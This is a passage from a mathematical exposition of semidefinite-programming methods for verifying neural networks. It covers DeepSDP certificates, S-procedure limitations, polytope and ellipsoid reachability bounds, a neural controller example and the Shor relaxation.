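$$A=\begin{bmatrix}W^0&0&0\\0&W^1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{bmatrix}b^0\\b^1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0&I&0\\0&0&I\end{bmatrix}.$$

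The vector $A\mathbf{x}+b$ contains every pre-activation in the network, and $B\mathbf{x}$ contains every neuron output. The last block column of $A$ is zero because the last hidden layer feeds no further neurons. The first block column of $B$ is zero because the input is not the output of any neuron. All the hidden layers together now satisfy a single equation, and the output is an affine function of the last layer:

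$$B\mathbf{x}=\phi(A\mathbf{x}+b),\qquad f(x)=W^LE^L\mathbf{x}+b^L .$$

This has the same form as a network with one hidden layer, so the construction carries over with $v=(\mathbf{x},1)$ and

$$R_{\rm in}=\begin{bmatrix}E^0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad
R_{\rm mid}=\begin{bmatrix}A&b\\B&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad
R_{\rm out}=\begin{bmatrix}E^0&0\\W^LE^L&b^L\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Because $Q$ now acts on all the neurons at once, it can contain pairwise slope constraints between neurons in different layers.

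Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, assemble part of the middle term neuron by neuron. For each neuron, a matrix with three rows extracts its pre-activation, its output and the constant 1 from the stacked vector. They can then add any valid quadratic inequality for that neuron to the sum, with its own nonnegative multiplier. They obtain such inequalities by fitting them to sampled points of an activation curve such as $\tanh$, then proving them valid over the whole interval. Different neurons may have different activation functions, since only the pairwise slope constraints require a shared one.

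### The theorem and its proof

Let $P$ satisfy its quadratic inequality at every $x\in X$, and let $Q$ satisfy its own at every input-output pair of the activation functions. The theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues states that if the matrix inequality holds for one such pair $(P,Q)$, then

$$\begin{bmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{bmatrix}^TS\begin{bmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{bmatrix}\le 0\qquad\text{for every }x\in X .$$

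With the matrix $S$ of a half-space, this means $c^Tf(x)\le d$ on the whole input set.

To prove it, take any $x\in X$, run the network on it, and let $v$ be the stacked vector of the input, all the neuron outputs and 1. Multiplying the matrix inequality by $v^T$ on the left and $v$ on the right gives

$$v^TM_{\rm in}(P)v+v^TM_{\rm mid}(Q)v+v^TM_{\rm out}(S)v\le 0 .$$

The first term equals the quadratic form of $P$ at $(x,1)$, which is nonnegative because $x$ lies in $X$. The second equals the quadratic form of $Q$ at the vector of pre-activations, neuron outputs and 1. It is nonnegative because the network really computed those outputs from those pre-activations. Since the sum of the three terms is at most zero, the third must be at most zero. By the definition of $R_{\rm out}$, the third term is the quadratic form of $S$ at $(x,f(x),1)$, which for a half-space is $2(c^Tf(x)-d)$. As $x$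 was arbitrary, the claim holds for all of $X$. $\square$

The second step uses the inequality for $Q$ only at pre-activations that some $x\in X$ produces, so constraints based on pre-activation bounds are sound, even though the theorem stated by Fazlyab and colleagues requires $Q$ to be valid for every real pre-activation.

The matrix inequality is a stronger condition than safety requires. It must hold for every real vector $v$, including vectors whose neuron-output entries are not what the network would compute from the input entries. A computer can check the inequality through eigenvalues, without going through the inputs one by one, but some true safety claims do not pass this check.

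Other papers write the condition with different signs. Azuma and colleagues put the constant 1 first and require the sum to be positive semidefinite, which is the same program after reversing all signs and reordering the rows and columns. Xue and colleagues use the same sign as here for the matrix inequality but write the safety condition as "at least zero". This is a slip, because their example, a bound on how much the network amplifies its input, requires "at most zero".

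Fazlyab and colleagues also apply the argument without an input set. If $M_{\rm mid}(Q)\preceq M_{\rm out}(Q_f)$ for some valid $Q$, then the quadratic form of $Q_f$ is nonnegative at $(x,f(x),1)$ for every real input $x$. The whole network then satisfies a quadratic constraint, as a single activation function does.

### A certificate for one neuron

The smallest example is the network $f(x)=y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on the interval $[-1,1]$, with the claim $y\le 1$. The following identity proves it:

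$$1-y=\tfrac12(1-x^2)+\tfrac14(1-x)^2+\tfrac14(2y-x-1)^2-(y^2-xy).$$

Expanding the right-hand side verifies the identity. The constants $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ add up to 1. The $x^2$ coefficients $-\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$ cancel, as do the terms $-\tfrac12x$ and $\tfrac12x$. The second square also contributes $y^2-xy-y$, and the last bracket removes $y^2-xy$, which leaves $1-y$. The identity holds for all real $x$ and $y$, whether or not $y$ is the ReLU of $x$.

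The term $\tfrac12(1-x^2)$ comes from the box inequality $(x+1)(1-x)\ge 0$ with multiplier $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and it is nonnegative on the input set. The last term comes from the ReLU equation $y(y-x)=0$ with multiplier $\lambda=1$, and it is zero whenever $y$ is the network's output. The two squares are never negative, so $1-y\ge 0$ for every input in the set. At $x=0.5$, the four terms are 0.375, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0, which sum to $0.5=1-y$.

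DeepSDP finds the same proof as a matrix. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, $\lambda=1$, $\nu=\eta=0$ and $c=d=1$, the three terms acting on $(x,y,1)$ are

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\rm in}(P)}+\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\rm mid}(Q)}+\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&-2\end{bmatrix}}_{M_{\rm out}(S)}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\1&-2&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

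The sum has eigenvalues $0$, $-1$ and $-3$, so it is negative semidefinite and the theorem applies. Its quadratic form is $-2$ times the sum of the two squares in the identity. The square $(1-x)^2$ comes from the eigenvector $(1,0,-1)$ with eigenvalue $-1$, and $(2y-x-1)^2$ comes from $(1,-2,1)$ with eigenvalue $-3$. The eigenvector for $0$ is $(1,1,1)$, which corresponds to $x=y=1$, where the network reaches its maximum. The matrix has such a zero eigenvalue whenever $d$ equals the true maximum, because all three terms in the proof are zero at a maximising input.

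The certificate is not unique. The multipliers $\gamma=\tfrac12$, $\lambda=2$, $\nu=1$ and $\eta=0$ also prove $y\le 1$, and they leave only the single square $(2y-x-1)^2$.

The first certificate proves more than the claim about ReLU. Because $\lambda$ is positive, the only condition it needs on $y$ is $y(y-x)\le 0$; it does not use $y\ge 0$ or $y\ge x$. This condition holds whenever $y$ lies between 0 and $x$, as $\tanh(x)$ does, so the same matrix proves $\tanh(x)\le 1$ on $[-1,1]$. The bound is loose, since the true maximum there is about 0.762.

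### The S-procedure and its easy direction

The proof uses the S-procedure, a method from robust control that adds up quadratic inequalities with multipliers. According to *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007), Lur'e and Postnikov probably first used the idea in practice in the 1940s, when studying the stability of control systems. The S stands for stability and is unrelated to the safe-set matrix $S$.

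DeepSDP needs only the easy direction, that the conclusion follows if suitable multipliers exist. In 1971, Yakubovich proved the converse, that every true conclusion has such multipliers, for a single quadratic premise that some point satisfies strictly. This result, the S-lemma, does not apply to DeepSDP, which uses at least one premise for the input set and three for each ReLU neuron. For several premises, Stanford University's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) calls the method "lossy", meaning that the multiplier condition is sufficient but not necessary.

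Pólik and Terlaky give a short example of the loss. The inequalities $u^2\ge 1$, $v^2\ge 1$, $u\ge 0$ and $v\ge 0$ together imply $uv\ge 1$, because both numbers are at least 1. A proof by multipliers would need nonnegative numbers $a_1,\dots,a_4$ for which

$$uv-1-a_1(u^2-1)-a_2(v^2-1)-a_3u-a_4v\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all real }u,v .$$

If $a_1$ or $a_2$ is positive, the left-hand side goes to minus infinity as $u$ or $v$ grows with the other held at zero. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both zero, it goes to minus infinity in at least one direction along $u=-v$, because $uv$ becomes $-u^2$. So no multipliers exist, even though the conclusion is true.

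### When the program is infeasible

The matrix inequality is infeasible for every unsafe network and for some safe ones, so infeasibility alone doesn't show whether a network is safe. Fazlyab and colleagues describe the network as "deemed unsafe" in the caption of a figure showing this outcome, but the phrase should be read as "not proved safe".

The ReLU neuron from the last example can already make the program infeasible for a true claim. Let $x$ range over $[-5,1]$ instead of $[-1,1]$. The maximum of $y$ is still 1, but the box inequality is now $(x+5)(1-x)\ge 0$, and the matrix for the claim $y\le d$ becomes

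$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-2\gamma&\lambda&-4\gamma-\nu\\ \lambda&-2\lambda&1+\nu+\eta\\ -4\gamma-\nu&1+\nu+\eta&10\gamma-2d\end{bmatrix}.$$

The Stanford notes explain how a positive semidefinite matrix can prove that a linear matrix inequality has no solution. Here one can use

$$G=\frac18\begin{bmatrix}32&18&2\\18&18&9\\2&9&8\end{bmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 0, about 1.6 and about 5.7. If $M$ were negative semidefinite, the trace of $MG$ could not be positive. Multiplying out gives

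$$\mathrm{tr}(MG)=\tfrac74\nu+\tfrac94\eta+\tfrac94-2d .$$

The multipliers $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ do not appear in the trace, and $\nu$ and $\eta$ are nonnegative. The trace is therefore positive whenever $d<1.125$, so no choice of multipliers certifies such a bound. At $d=1.125$ the inequality becomes feasible, with $\gamma=\tfrac18$, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $\nu=\eta=0$. The method therefore cannot prove that $y\le 1.1$, although $y$ never exceeds 1.

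This failure depends on which inequalities the program contains. Interval propagation shows at once that $y$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding this fact as the quadratic inequality $y(1-y)\ge 0$ makes the claim $y\le 1$ provable, because

$$1-y=y(1-y)+(1-y)^2 .$$

An infeasible program therefore means only that no combination of the listed inequalities with fixed weights proves the property. Adding more inequalities may still make a proof possible.

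### The size of the program

The matrix has one row for each of the $n_0$ inputs, one for each of the $n$ hidden neurons and one for the constant, so its side length is $n_0+n+1$. The outputs add no rows, because they are affine functions of the last hidden layer. There are $n_0$ multipliers for a box input set, $3n$ for the individual ReLU neurons and up to $n(n-1)/2$ for pairs of neurons.

In one experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues used random networks with two inputs, two outputs and up to four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The deepest of these has 400 hidden neurons and a 403 × 403 matrix with 81,406 distinct entries. There are 2 multipliers for the box and 1,200 for individual neurons. Coupling every pair of neurons adds 79,800, for a total of 81,002. They found that coupling neurons in the same layer was unnecessary, and leaving out those 19,800 multipliers reduces the total to 61,202.

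The table compares this network with the one-neuron example and a digit classifier that has 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Side of the matrix | Multipliers without pairs | Multipliers for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 inputs, four layers of 100 | 400 | 403 | 1,202 | 79,800 |
| 784 inputs, three layers of 100 | 300 | 1,085 | 1,684 | 44,850 |

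The classifier has fewer neurons than the second network but a much larger matrix, because every pixel needs its own row.

### Several safety inequalities

Because the theorem proves one quadratic inequality at a time, Fazlyab and colleagues solve one program for each of the $m$ inequalities that define the safe set:

$$M_{\rm in}(P_i)+M_{\rm mid}(Q_i)+M_{\rm out}(S_i)\preceq 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,m .$$

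For the image of a 7, this means solving nine programs that share the network and the input set and differ only in the vector $c$. Each program has its own multipliers, because the inputs that bring the score for 1 closest to the score for 7 may differ from those that do so for 9.

Adding the nine safety matrices together and solving once would not prove safety, because it would bound only the sum of the nine leads. This shows that the average score of the rivals does not exceed the score of 7, but one rival's score could still exceed it if the others were low enough.

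One can also place the nine matrices along the diagonal of a single large matrix and require that matrix to be negative semidefinite. This is equivalent to the nine separate conditions, but the blocks share no unknowns, so solving them together gains nothing. Solving them separately also gives a result for each digit. If only the program for digit 1 is infeasible, the other eight digits are ruled out as misclassifications, and only the comparison between 7 and 1 needs a tighter method or a search for a misclassified image.

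## From a yes-or-no certificate to a bounding polytope or ellipsoid

The feasibility problem gives a verdict only for the value of $d$ that the user supplies. As in the first toy problem, a solver can instead treat $d$ as another unknown and minimise it:

$$\min_{P,\,Q,\,d}\ d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(S)\preceq 0 .$$

The result is the smallest upper bound on $c^Tf(x)$ that the listed inequalities can prove. For the single ReLU neuron on $[-5,1]$, this bound is the 1.125 found earlier. Replacing $c$ by $-c$ gives a lower bound, which for the same neuron is $y\ge 0$, with $\eta=1$ and every other multiplier zero. The two bounds place the output in $[0,1.125]$, while its true range is $[0,1]$.

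### Polytopes and the choice of directions

A network with several outputs needs more directions. Fazlyab and colleagues fix vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$, solve one program for each, and intersect the resulting half-spaces:

$$f(X)\subseteq\{q : c_i^Tq\le d_i,\ i=1,\dots,m\}.$$

The directions $\pm e_j$ give a box. If the safe set is a polytope, its normals are the only directions needed. Choosing directions is harder when there is no safe set to take them from, or when the polytope will be the input set for a further calculation.

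A bad choice of directions can make the polytope much too large even if every $d_i$ is exact. For example, if a network has one neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ and two outputs, both equal to $y$, its output set is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The four axis directions give the correct bounds 0 and 1 for each output, but these bounds define the whole unit square. Adding the directions $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ gives $d=0$ for both and reduces the square to the segment.

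Adding more directions cannot remove all of the excess if the output set is not convex. For example, a network with outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$ produces two segments that meet at the origin. Any intersection of half-spaces that contains both segments also contains the triangle between them, including the point $(0.5,0.5)$, which the network never produces. This excess doesn't matter if the safe set is convex, but it does if the user wants to show that the output avoids an obstacle inside the triangle.

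In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) distinguish shape mismatch, the error from badly chosen directions, from propagation error, which a loose relaxation causes. They derive the directions from the network. If the input to an affine layer with weight matrix $W$ satisfies $Cx\le h$, they use the rows of $CW^\dagger$ as directions for its output, where $W^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, they add the directions in which its output cannot vary. After a ReLU layer, they add $-e_j$ for every neuron, because the outputs cannot be negative. Finally, they discard directions nearly parallel to others.

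According to *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2021), even an expert may not be able to supply suitable directions by hand. The paper's method generates them from a local linear approximation of the system and from the principal components of sampled trajectories.

Each additional direction requires solving one more program. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), which uses linear relaxations, the bounding sets became tighter as the number of facets rose from 4 to 8 to 35, and the computation time grew in proportion. Semidefinite programs take more computation. Khalife and colleagues took 378 seconds on average to bound the two outputs of $\tanh$ networks with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons from above and below, using nine quadratic inequalities per neuron.

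The number of directions also grows with the number of outputs. The axis directions $\pm e_i$ and diagonals $\pm e_i\pm e_j$ total 8 in two dimensions and 72 in six. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, therefore recommend ellipsoids in higher dimensions, where good facets are hard to find.

### The smallest ellipsoid

An ellipsoid in the output space has the form $\{q:\|Kq+r\|_2\le 1\}$, with $K$ symmetric and positive definite. Its centre is $-K^{-1}r$ and its volume is proportional to $1/\det K$. For this safe set the matrix $S$ is

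$$S=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&K^2&Kr\\0&r^TK&r^Tr-1\end{bmatrix},$$

because its quadratic form at $(x,f(x),1)$ equals $\|Kf(x)+r\|_2^2-1$. If $K$ and $r$ are unknowns, minimising $-\log\det K$ subject to the DeepSDP inequality finds the ellipsoid of smallest volume that the method can certify. The objective is convex, but the entries $K^2$, $Kr$ and $r^Tr$ are quadratic in the unknowns, so the constraint is no longer a linear matrix inequality.

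Fazlyab and colleagues fix this in their paper on probabilistic verification. For one hidden layer, with $v=(x,y,1)$ as before, define

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}0\\ (W^1)^TK\\ (b^1)^TK+r^T\end{bmatrix},\qquad N=M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)-ee^T,$$

where $e$ is the unit vector that picks out the constant 1. Then $F^Tv=Kf(x)+r$ whenever $v$ comes from the network, and $M_{\rm out}(S)=FF^T-ee^T$. The DeepSDP condition becomes $N+FF^T\preceq 0$, in which $N$ is affine in the multipliers and $F$ is affine in $K$ and $r$. Only the product $FF^T$ is quadratic. The Schur complement replaces this condition with

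$$\begin{bmatrix}N&F\\F^T&-I\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0,$$

which is linear in all the unknowns.

To see that the two conditions are equivalent, multiply the larger matrix by a vector $(v,w)$ on both sides. The result is

$$v^TNv+2w^TF^Tv-w^Tw .$$

For fixed $v$, this expression is largest at $w=F^Tv$, where it equals $v^T(N+FF^T)v$. It is therefore nonpositive for all $v$ and $w$ exactly when $N+FF^T\preceq 0$. The step adds one row per network output to the matrix but no new unknowns.

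The original program's feasible set is convex, so the DeepSDP paper's description of the program as nonconvex in $K$ and $r$ is too strong. The linear matrix inequality has the same unknowns and the same solutions, and the solutions of a linear matrix inequality always form a convex set. The original constraint only requires the quadratic term to be small enough, as in $a^2\le t$, which is a convex but nonlinear condition on $a$ and $t$. The Schur complement puts the constraint into a form that a semidefinite solver accepts.

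Deeper networks can use the same construction with the stacked vector of all layers. Alternatively, Fazlyab and colleagues compute an ellipsoid for each layer in turn and use it as the input set for the next layer. Each ellipsoid must therefore have positive volume in its layer's space, which they ensure by assuming that the layers never get wider and that the weight matrices have full rank. The program itself can also fail when the output set is flat. For example, the diagonal segment above fits into ellipsoids of arbitrarily small area, so $-\log\det K$ has no minimum.

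They tested the program on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. The input was Gaussian, and they used its 95% confidence ellipsoid as the input set. The ellipsoid the program returns therefore contains the output with probability at least 95%. They plotted it against 10,000 sampled outputs.

### What an ellipsoid gives up

An ellipsoid needs only one program and no choice of directions, but it can be looser than the half-spaces even in one dimension. With a single output the ellipsoid is an interval $|ay+b|\le 1$ of length $2/a$. For $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$, two half-space programs give the exact range $[0,1]$. The ellipsoid program, with the same box and ReLU constraints, gives $[-1,1]$. The certificate for this interval is

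$$1-y^2=(1-x^2)+(x-y)^2-2(y^2-xy).$$

No interval shorter than 2 has a certificate. Such a certificate would show that $1-(ay+b)^2$ is at least a weighted sum of $1-x^2$, $y(y-x)$, $y-x$ and $y$ for all real $x$ and $y$, with nonnegative weights on the inequalities. Each of these four terms averages to zero over the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the average of $(ay+b)^2$, which is $a^2+b^2$, is at most 1. Therefore $a\le 1$, and the length is at least 2. The network never produces the second point, but the weighted inequalities do not exclude it. As in the earlier example on $[-5,1]$, adding $y(1-y)\ge 0$ gives the exact output interval $[0,1]$, because $1-(2y-1)^2=4y(1-y)$.

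More generally, the half-space program is at least as tight as any certified ellipsoid in every direction. Let $m=K^{-1}c$ and $u=Kq+r$, and let $d=\|m\|-m^Tr$ be the largest value of $c^Tq$ on the ellipsoid. Then

$$2(d-c^Tq)=\|m\|\,(1-\|u\|^2)+\|m\|\,\Bigl\|u-\frac{m}{\|m\|}\Bigr\|^2 .$$

The last term is a square, so multiplying the ellipsoid's multipliers by $\|m\|$ gives a valid certificate for the half-space $c^Tq\le d$. Solving the half-space program may give a smaller $d$, because its multipliers can differ for each direction, whereas an ellipsoid must use one set for all directions.

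### A neural controller and an invariant square

Fazlyab and colleagues applied the half-space program to a small control problem. The system has a state $x_t$ with two coordinates and a control input $u_t$, and evolves as

$$x_{t+1}=Jx_t+gu_t,\qquad J=1.2\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The control input must stay between $-1$ and $1$ and both state coordinates between $-5$ and $5$. A model predictive controller handles such limits by planning a sequence of inputs over a finite horizon, applying the first, and planning again from the new state. Solving an optimisation problem at every step is slow, so a network was trained on the controller's decisions at 6,284 random states to imitate it. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and one output.

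The trained network may ask for a control input outside the permitted range, so the system clips its output $f(x)$ to $[\underline u,\bar u]$. Two extra ReLU layers reproduce the clipping exactly:

$$s_1=\max(f(x)-\underline u,\,0),\qquad s_2=\max(\bar u-\underline u-s_1,\,0),\qquad u=\bar u-s_2 .$$

With limits $-1$ and $1$, an output of 1.7 gives $s_1=2.7$, $s_2=0$ and $u=1$, while an output of 0.4 gives $s_1=1.4$, $s_2=0.6$ and $u=0.4$. The full network has 50 hidden neurons, and the DeepSDP matrix is 53 × 53.

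The next state depends on both the current state and the control input. This is where the rows of $S$ that belong to the input are useful. To bound the next state in the direction $c$, the program uses

$$S=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&J^Tc\\0&0&g^Tc\\c^TJ&c^Tg&-2d\end{bmatrix},$$

whose quadratic form is $2\bigl(c^T(Jx+gu)-d\bigr)$.

Fazlyab and colleagues wanted to find a positively invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. They took the square with $|x_1|,|x_2|\le\epsilon$ as the input set and computed a polytope containing every possible next state. If this polytope lies inside the square, the square is positively invariant, because the same argument applies again at each later step. The largest square they could certify has $\epsilon=0.65$, well inside the state limits of 5.

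This is close to the best possible result. At the corner $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, the first coordinate of the next state is $2.4\epsilon+u\ge 2.4\epsilon-1$. It can be at most $\epsilon$ only if $\epsilon\le 1/1.4\approx 0.714$, so no controller with these input limits can keep the system inside a larger square. The remaining difference may come from the trained network or the relaxation, and the certificate does not separate the two.

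The method checks only the squares the user proposes, but an invariant set may have another shape. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) optimises over the function that defines the set and adds invariance as a constraint.

### How errors accumulate over several steps

Some questions concern particular times, such as whether the system reaches a target within six steps. Fazlyab and colleagues also computed bounds for the first four steps from the certified square, each time using the polytope from the previous step as the new input set. This is sound because each polytope contains every state reachable at its step, so the polytope computed from it contains every state reachable at the next. But each polytope also contains states that the system cannot reach, and the next polytope has to contain their successors too.

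The effect can be large even if every bound is exact. Suppose a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step and starts in the square with half-width 1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has half-width $\sqrt2$. Rotating this box and enclosing it again gives half-width 2. After eight steps the true set is back at the original square, but the box has half-width 16. This growth is called the wrapping effect. If we add the four diagonal directions, the polytope matches the rotated square at every step.

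A relaxation adds its own error at each step, but in the control example invariance limits how much that error can grow. No reachable state lies outside the certified square, so intersecting each polytope with the square is always valid.

Hu and colleagues used the same step-by-step method for other neural controllers. For a system with two state coordinates and a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, they used eight directions and proved that every state in the initial set reaches the target in six steps without violating the state limits. For a quadrotor with six state coordinates, they used ellipsoids over ten steps of 0.1 seconds and again verified the specification. The step-by-step method can be accurate enough to verify specifications over short horizons.

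The alternative is to unroll the system, treating several steps as one deeper network and bounding its output directly from the initial set, without intermediate polytopes. In DeepSDP this would require a larger matrix: four steps of the control example have 200 hidden neurons and a 203 × 203 matrix. Entesari and Fazlyab unroll the system but compute the bounds by dividing the initial set into smaller boxes instead of using semidefinite programming. Their method produced considerably tighter sets than two earlier methods on the two-coordinate system of Hu and colleagues, especially at later steps. It solved 74 optimisation problems in total, whereas the other methods solved four per step.

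For an incomplete method, unrolling replaces the error from intermediate sets with the error of relaxing a deeper network, so the bound may not be tighter.

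## The Shor relaxation of the same network

DeepSDP looks for multipliers that bound the maximum of $c^Tf(x)$. The same quadratic inequalities allow another approach, which is to write the maximisation exactly and then enlarge the set of permitted points until the problem becomes convex. For a ReLU network with a box as its input set, the exact problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & c^T(W^Lx^L+b^L)\\
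\text{subject to}\quad & (x^0_j-\underline{x}_j)(\bar{x}_j-x^0_j)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every input } j,\\
& x^{k+1}\ge 0,\qquad x^{k+1}\ge W^kx^k+b^k,\\
& x^{k+1}\odot(x^{k+1}-W^kx^k-b^k)=0\quad\text{for } k=0,\dots,L-1,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The points that satisfy these conditions are exactly the runs of the network on permitted inputs, so the optimal value is the true maximum. The problem is as hard as exact verification because the quadratic equations are not convex.

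### Lifting the problem to a matrix

Stack the input, all the neuron outputs and the constant into $v=(x^0,\dots,x^L,1)$ and form the lifted matrix $G=vv^T$. Its entries are the products of all pairs of variables, and its last column is $v$ itself. For any symmetric matrix $M$,

$$v^TMv=\mathrm{tr}(MG),$$

so every quadratic condition on $v$ becomes a linear condition on $G$. A matrix has the form $vv^T$, with 1 as the last entry of $v$, exactly when it is positive semidefinite, has 1 in its last diagonal entry and has rank one. Rewriting the problem in terms of $G$ therefore changes nothing, except that the rank condition now contains all the nonconvexity.

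Deleting the rank condition leaves a semidefinite program called the Shor relaxation, after the mathematician Naum Shor. Every run of the network still corresponds to a permitted $G$ with the same objective value, so the maximum cannot decrease and is a certified upper bound. Under conditions given in the next section, this bound equals the DeepSDP bound from the same inequalities. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) applies this method to several kinds of verification problem.

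Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, trace the relaxation gap to one missing inequality. Write

$$G=\begin{bmatrix}\hat X&\hat x\\ \hat x^T&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The rank-one constraint requires $\hat X=\hat x\hat x^T$, but $G\succeq 0$ requires only $\hat X-\hat x\hat x^T\succeq 0$. The relaxation drops the opposite inequality, $\hat X-\hat x\hat x^T\preceq 0$, which is not convex. The diagonal entries of $\hat X$, which represent the squares of the variables, can therefore be larger than the squares of the corresponding entries of $\hat x$.

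### One neuron, entry by entry

For the network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $l\le x\le u$, the lifted matrix is

$$G=\begin{bmatrix}G_{xx}&G_{xy}&x\\G_{xy}&G_{yy}&y\\x&y&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the program maximises the entry $y$. The conditions translate as follows.

| Exact condition | Condition on $G$ |
|---|---|
| $(x-l)(u-x)\ge 0$ | $G_{xx}\le(l+u)x-lu$ |
| $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$ | unchanged |
| $y(y-x)=0$ | $G_{yy}=G_{xy}$ |
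| $G=vv^T$ | $G\succeq 0$, without the rank condition |

On the interval $[-5,1]$ the solution is

$$G=\begin{bmatrix}4&2.25&0.25\\2.25&2.25&1.125\\0.25&1.125&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which is the matrix that proved earlier that DeepSDP cannot certify a bound below 1.125. It satisfies every condition in the right-hand column of the table. It has $x=0.25$ and $y=1.125$, although the neuron would output 0.25 for that input, and the entry for $x^2$ is 4 instead of 0.0625.

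In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) explain how this can happen. A matrix of higher rank is a sum of several rank-one matrices, and the constraints apply only to the sum. Here $G$ is the average of the matrices $vv^T$ for two points $(x,y)$, approximately $(2.234,\,2.117)$ and $(-1.734,\,0.133)$. The first point lies outside the input interval, and neither lies on the ReLU curve. The product $y(y-x)$ is about $-0.248$ at the first point and $0.248$ at the second, so the average is zero and the ReLU equation holds for $G$.

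### Vectors in place of numbers

A positive semidefinite matrix of rank $r$ is a matrix of inner products between vectors in $r$ dimensions. For the single neuron there are three vectors $\vec x$, $\vec y$ and $\vec e$, with $G_{xy}=\vec x\cdot\vec y$, $G_{xx}=\|\vec x\|^2$ and so on. The last diagonal entry is 1, so $\vec e$ is a unit vector. The relaxation replaces each scalar with a vector that may point in any direction, and the scalar's value is that vector's component along $\vec e$, so $x=\vec x\cdot\vec e$ and $y=\vec y\cdot\vec e$.

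Raghunathan and colleagues used this picture to interpret the constraints. The input inequality keeps $\vec x$ inside a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)\vec e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec y\cdot(\vec y-\vec x)=0$, so $\vec y$ and $\vec y-\vec x$ are perpendicular. By Thales's theorem, $\vec y$ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec x$. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) instead writes the ReLU with the inequality $y(y-x)\le 0$, which allows $\vec y$ to lie anywhere in the ball bounded by that sphere. The inequalities $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$ cut off part of the ball with a plane perpendicular to $\vec e$, leaving a spherical cap.

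The ball has centre $\vec x/2$ and radius $\|\vec x\|/2$, so the largest possible value of $y$ is

$$\tfrac12\,(x+\|\vec x\|).$$

If $\vec x$ is parallel to $\vec e$, then $\|\vec x\|=|x|$ and this is exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Otherwise it exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by $\tfrac12(\|\vec x\|-|x|)$, the height of the cap. Ma and Sojoudi use this height to limit the error at each neuron. In the example on $[-5,1]$, $\|\vec x\|=2$ and $x=0.25$, so the cap has height $1.125-0.25=0.875$.

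The input inequality limits the length of $\vec x$ and gives

$$y\le\tfrac12\Bigl(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\Bigr).$$

If $l=-u$, this bound is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. For any other interval that contains zero in its interior, the bound lies above that edge except at the endpoints. The semidefinite relaxation is therefore never tighter than the triangle relaxation for a neuron in isolation.

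With two neurons it can be tighter, and the vector picture explains the bound of $1+\sqrt2$ in the earlier example with $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. With both inputs between $-1$ and 1, neither $\vec x_1$ nor $\vec x_2$ is longer than 1. Applying the formula to both neurons gives

$$y_1+y_2\le x_1+\tfrac12\bigl(\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|\bigr).$$

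The two lengths on the right are the diagonals of a parallelogram, and their squares add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2\le 4$. The lengths therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, and $x_1$ is at most 1.

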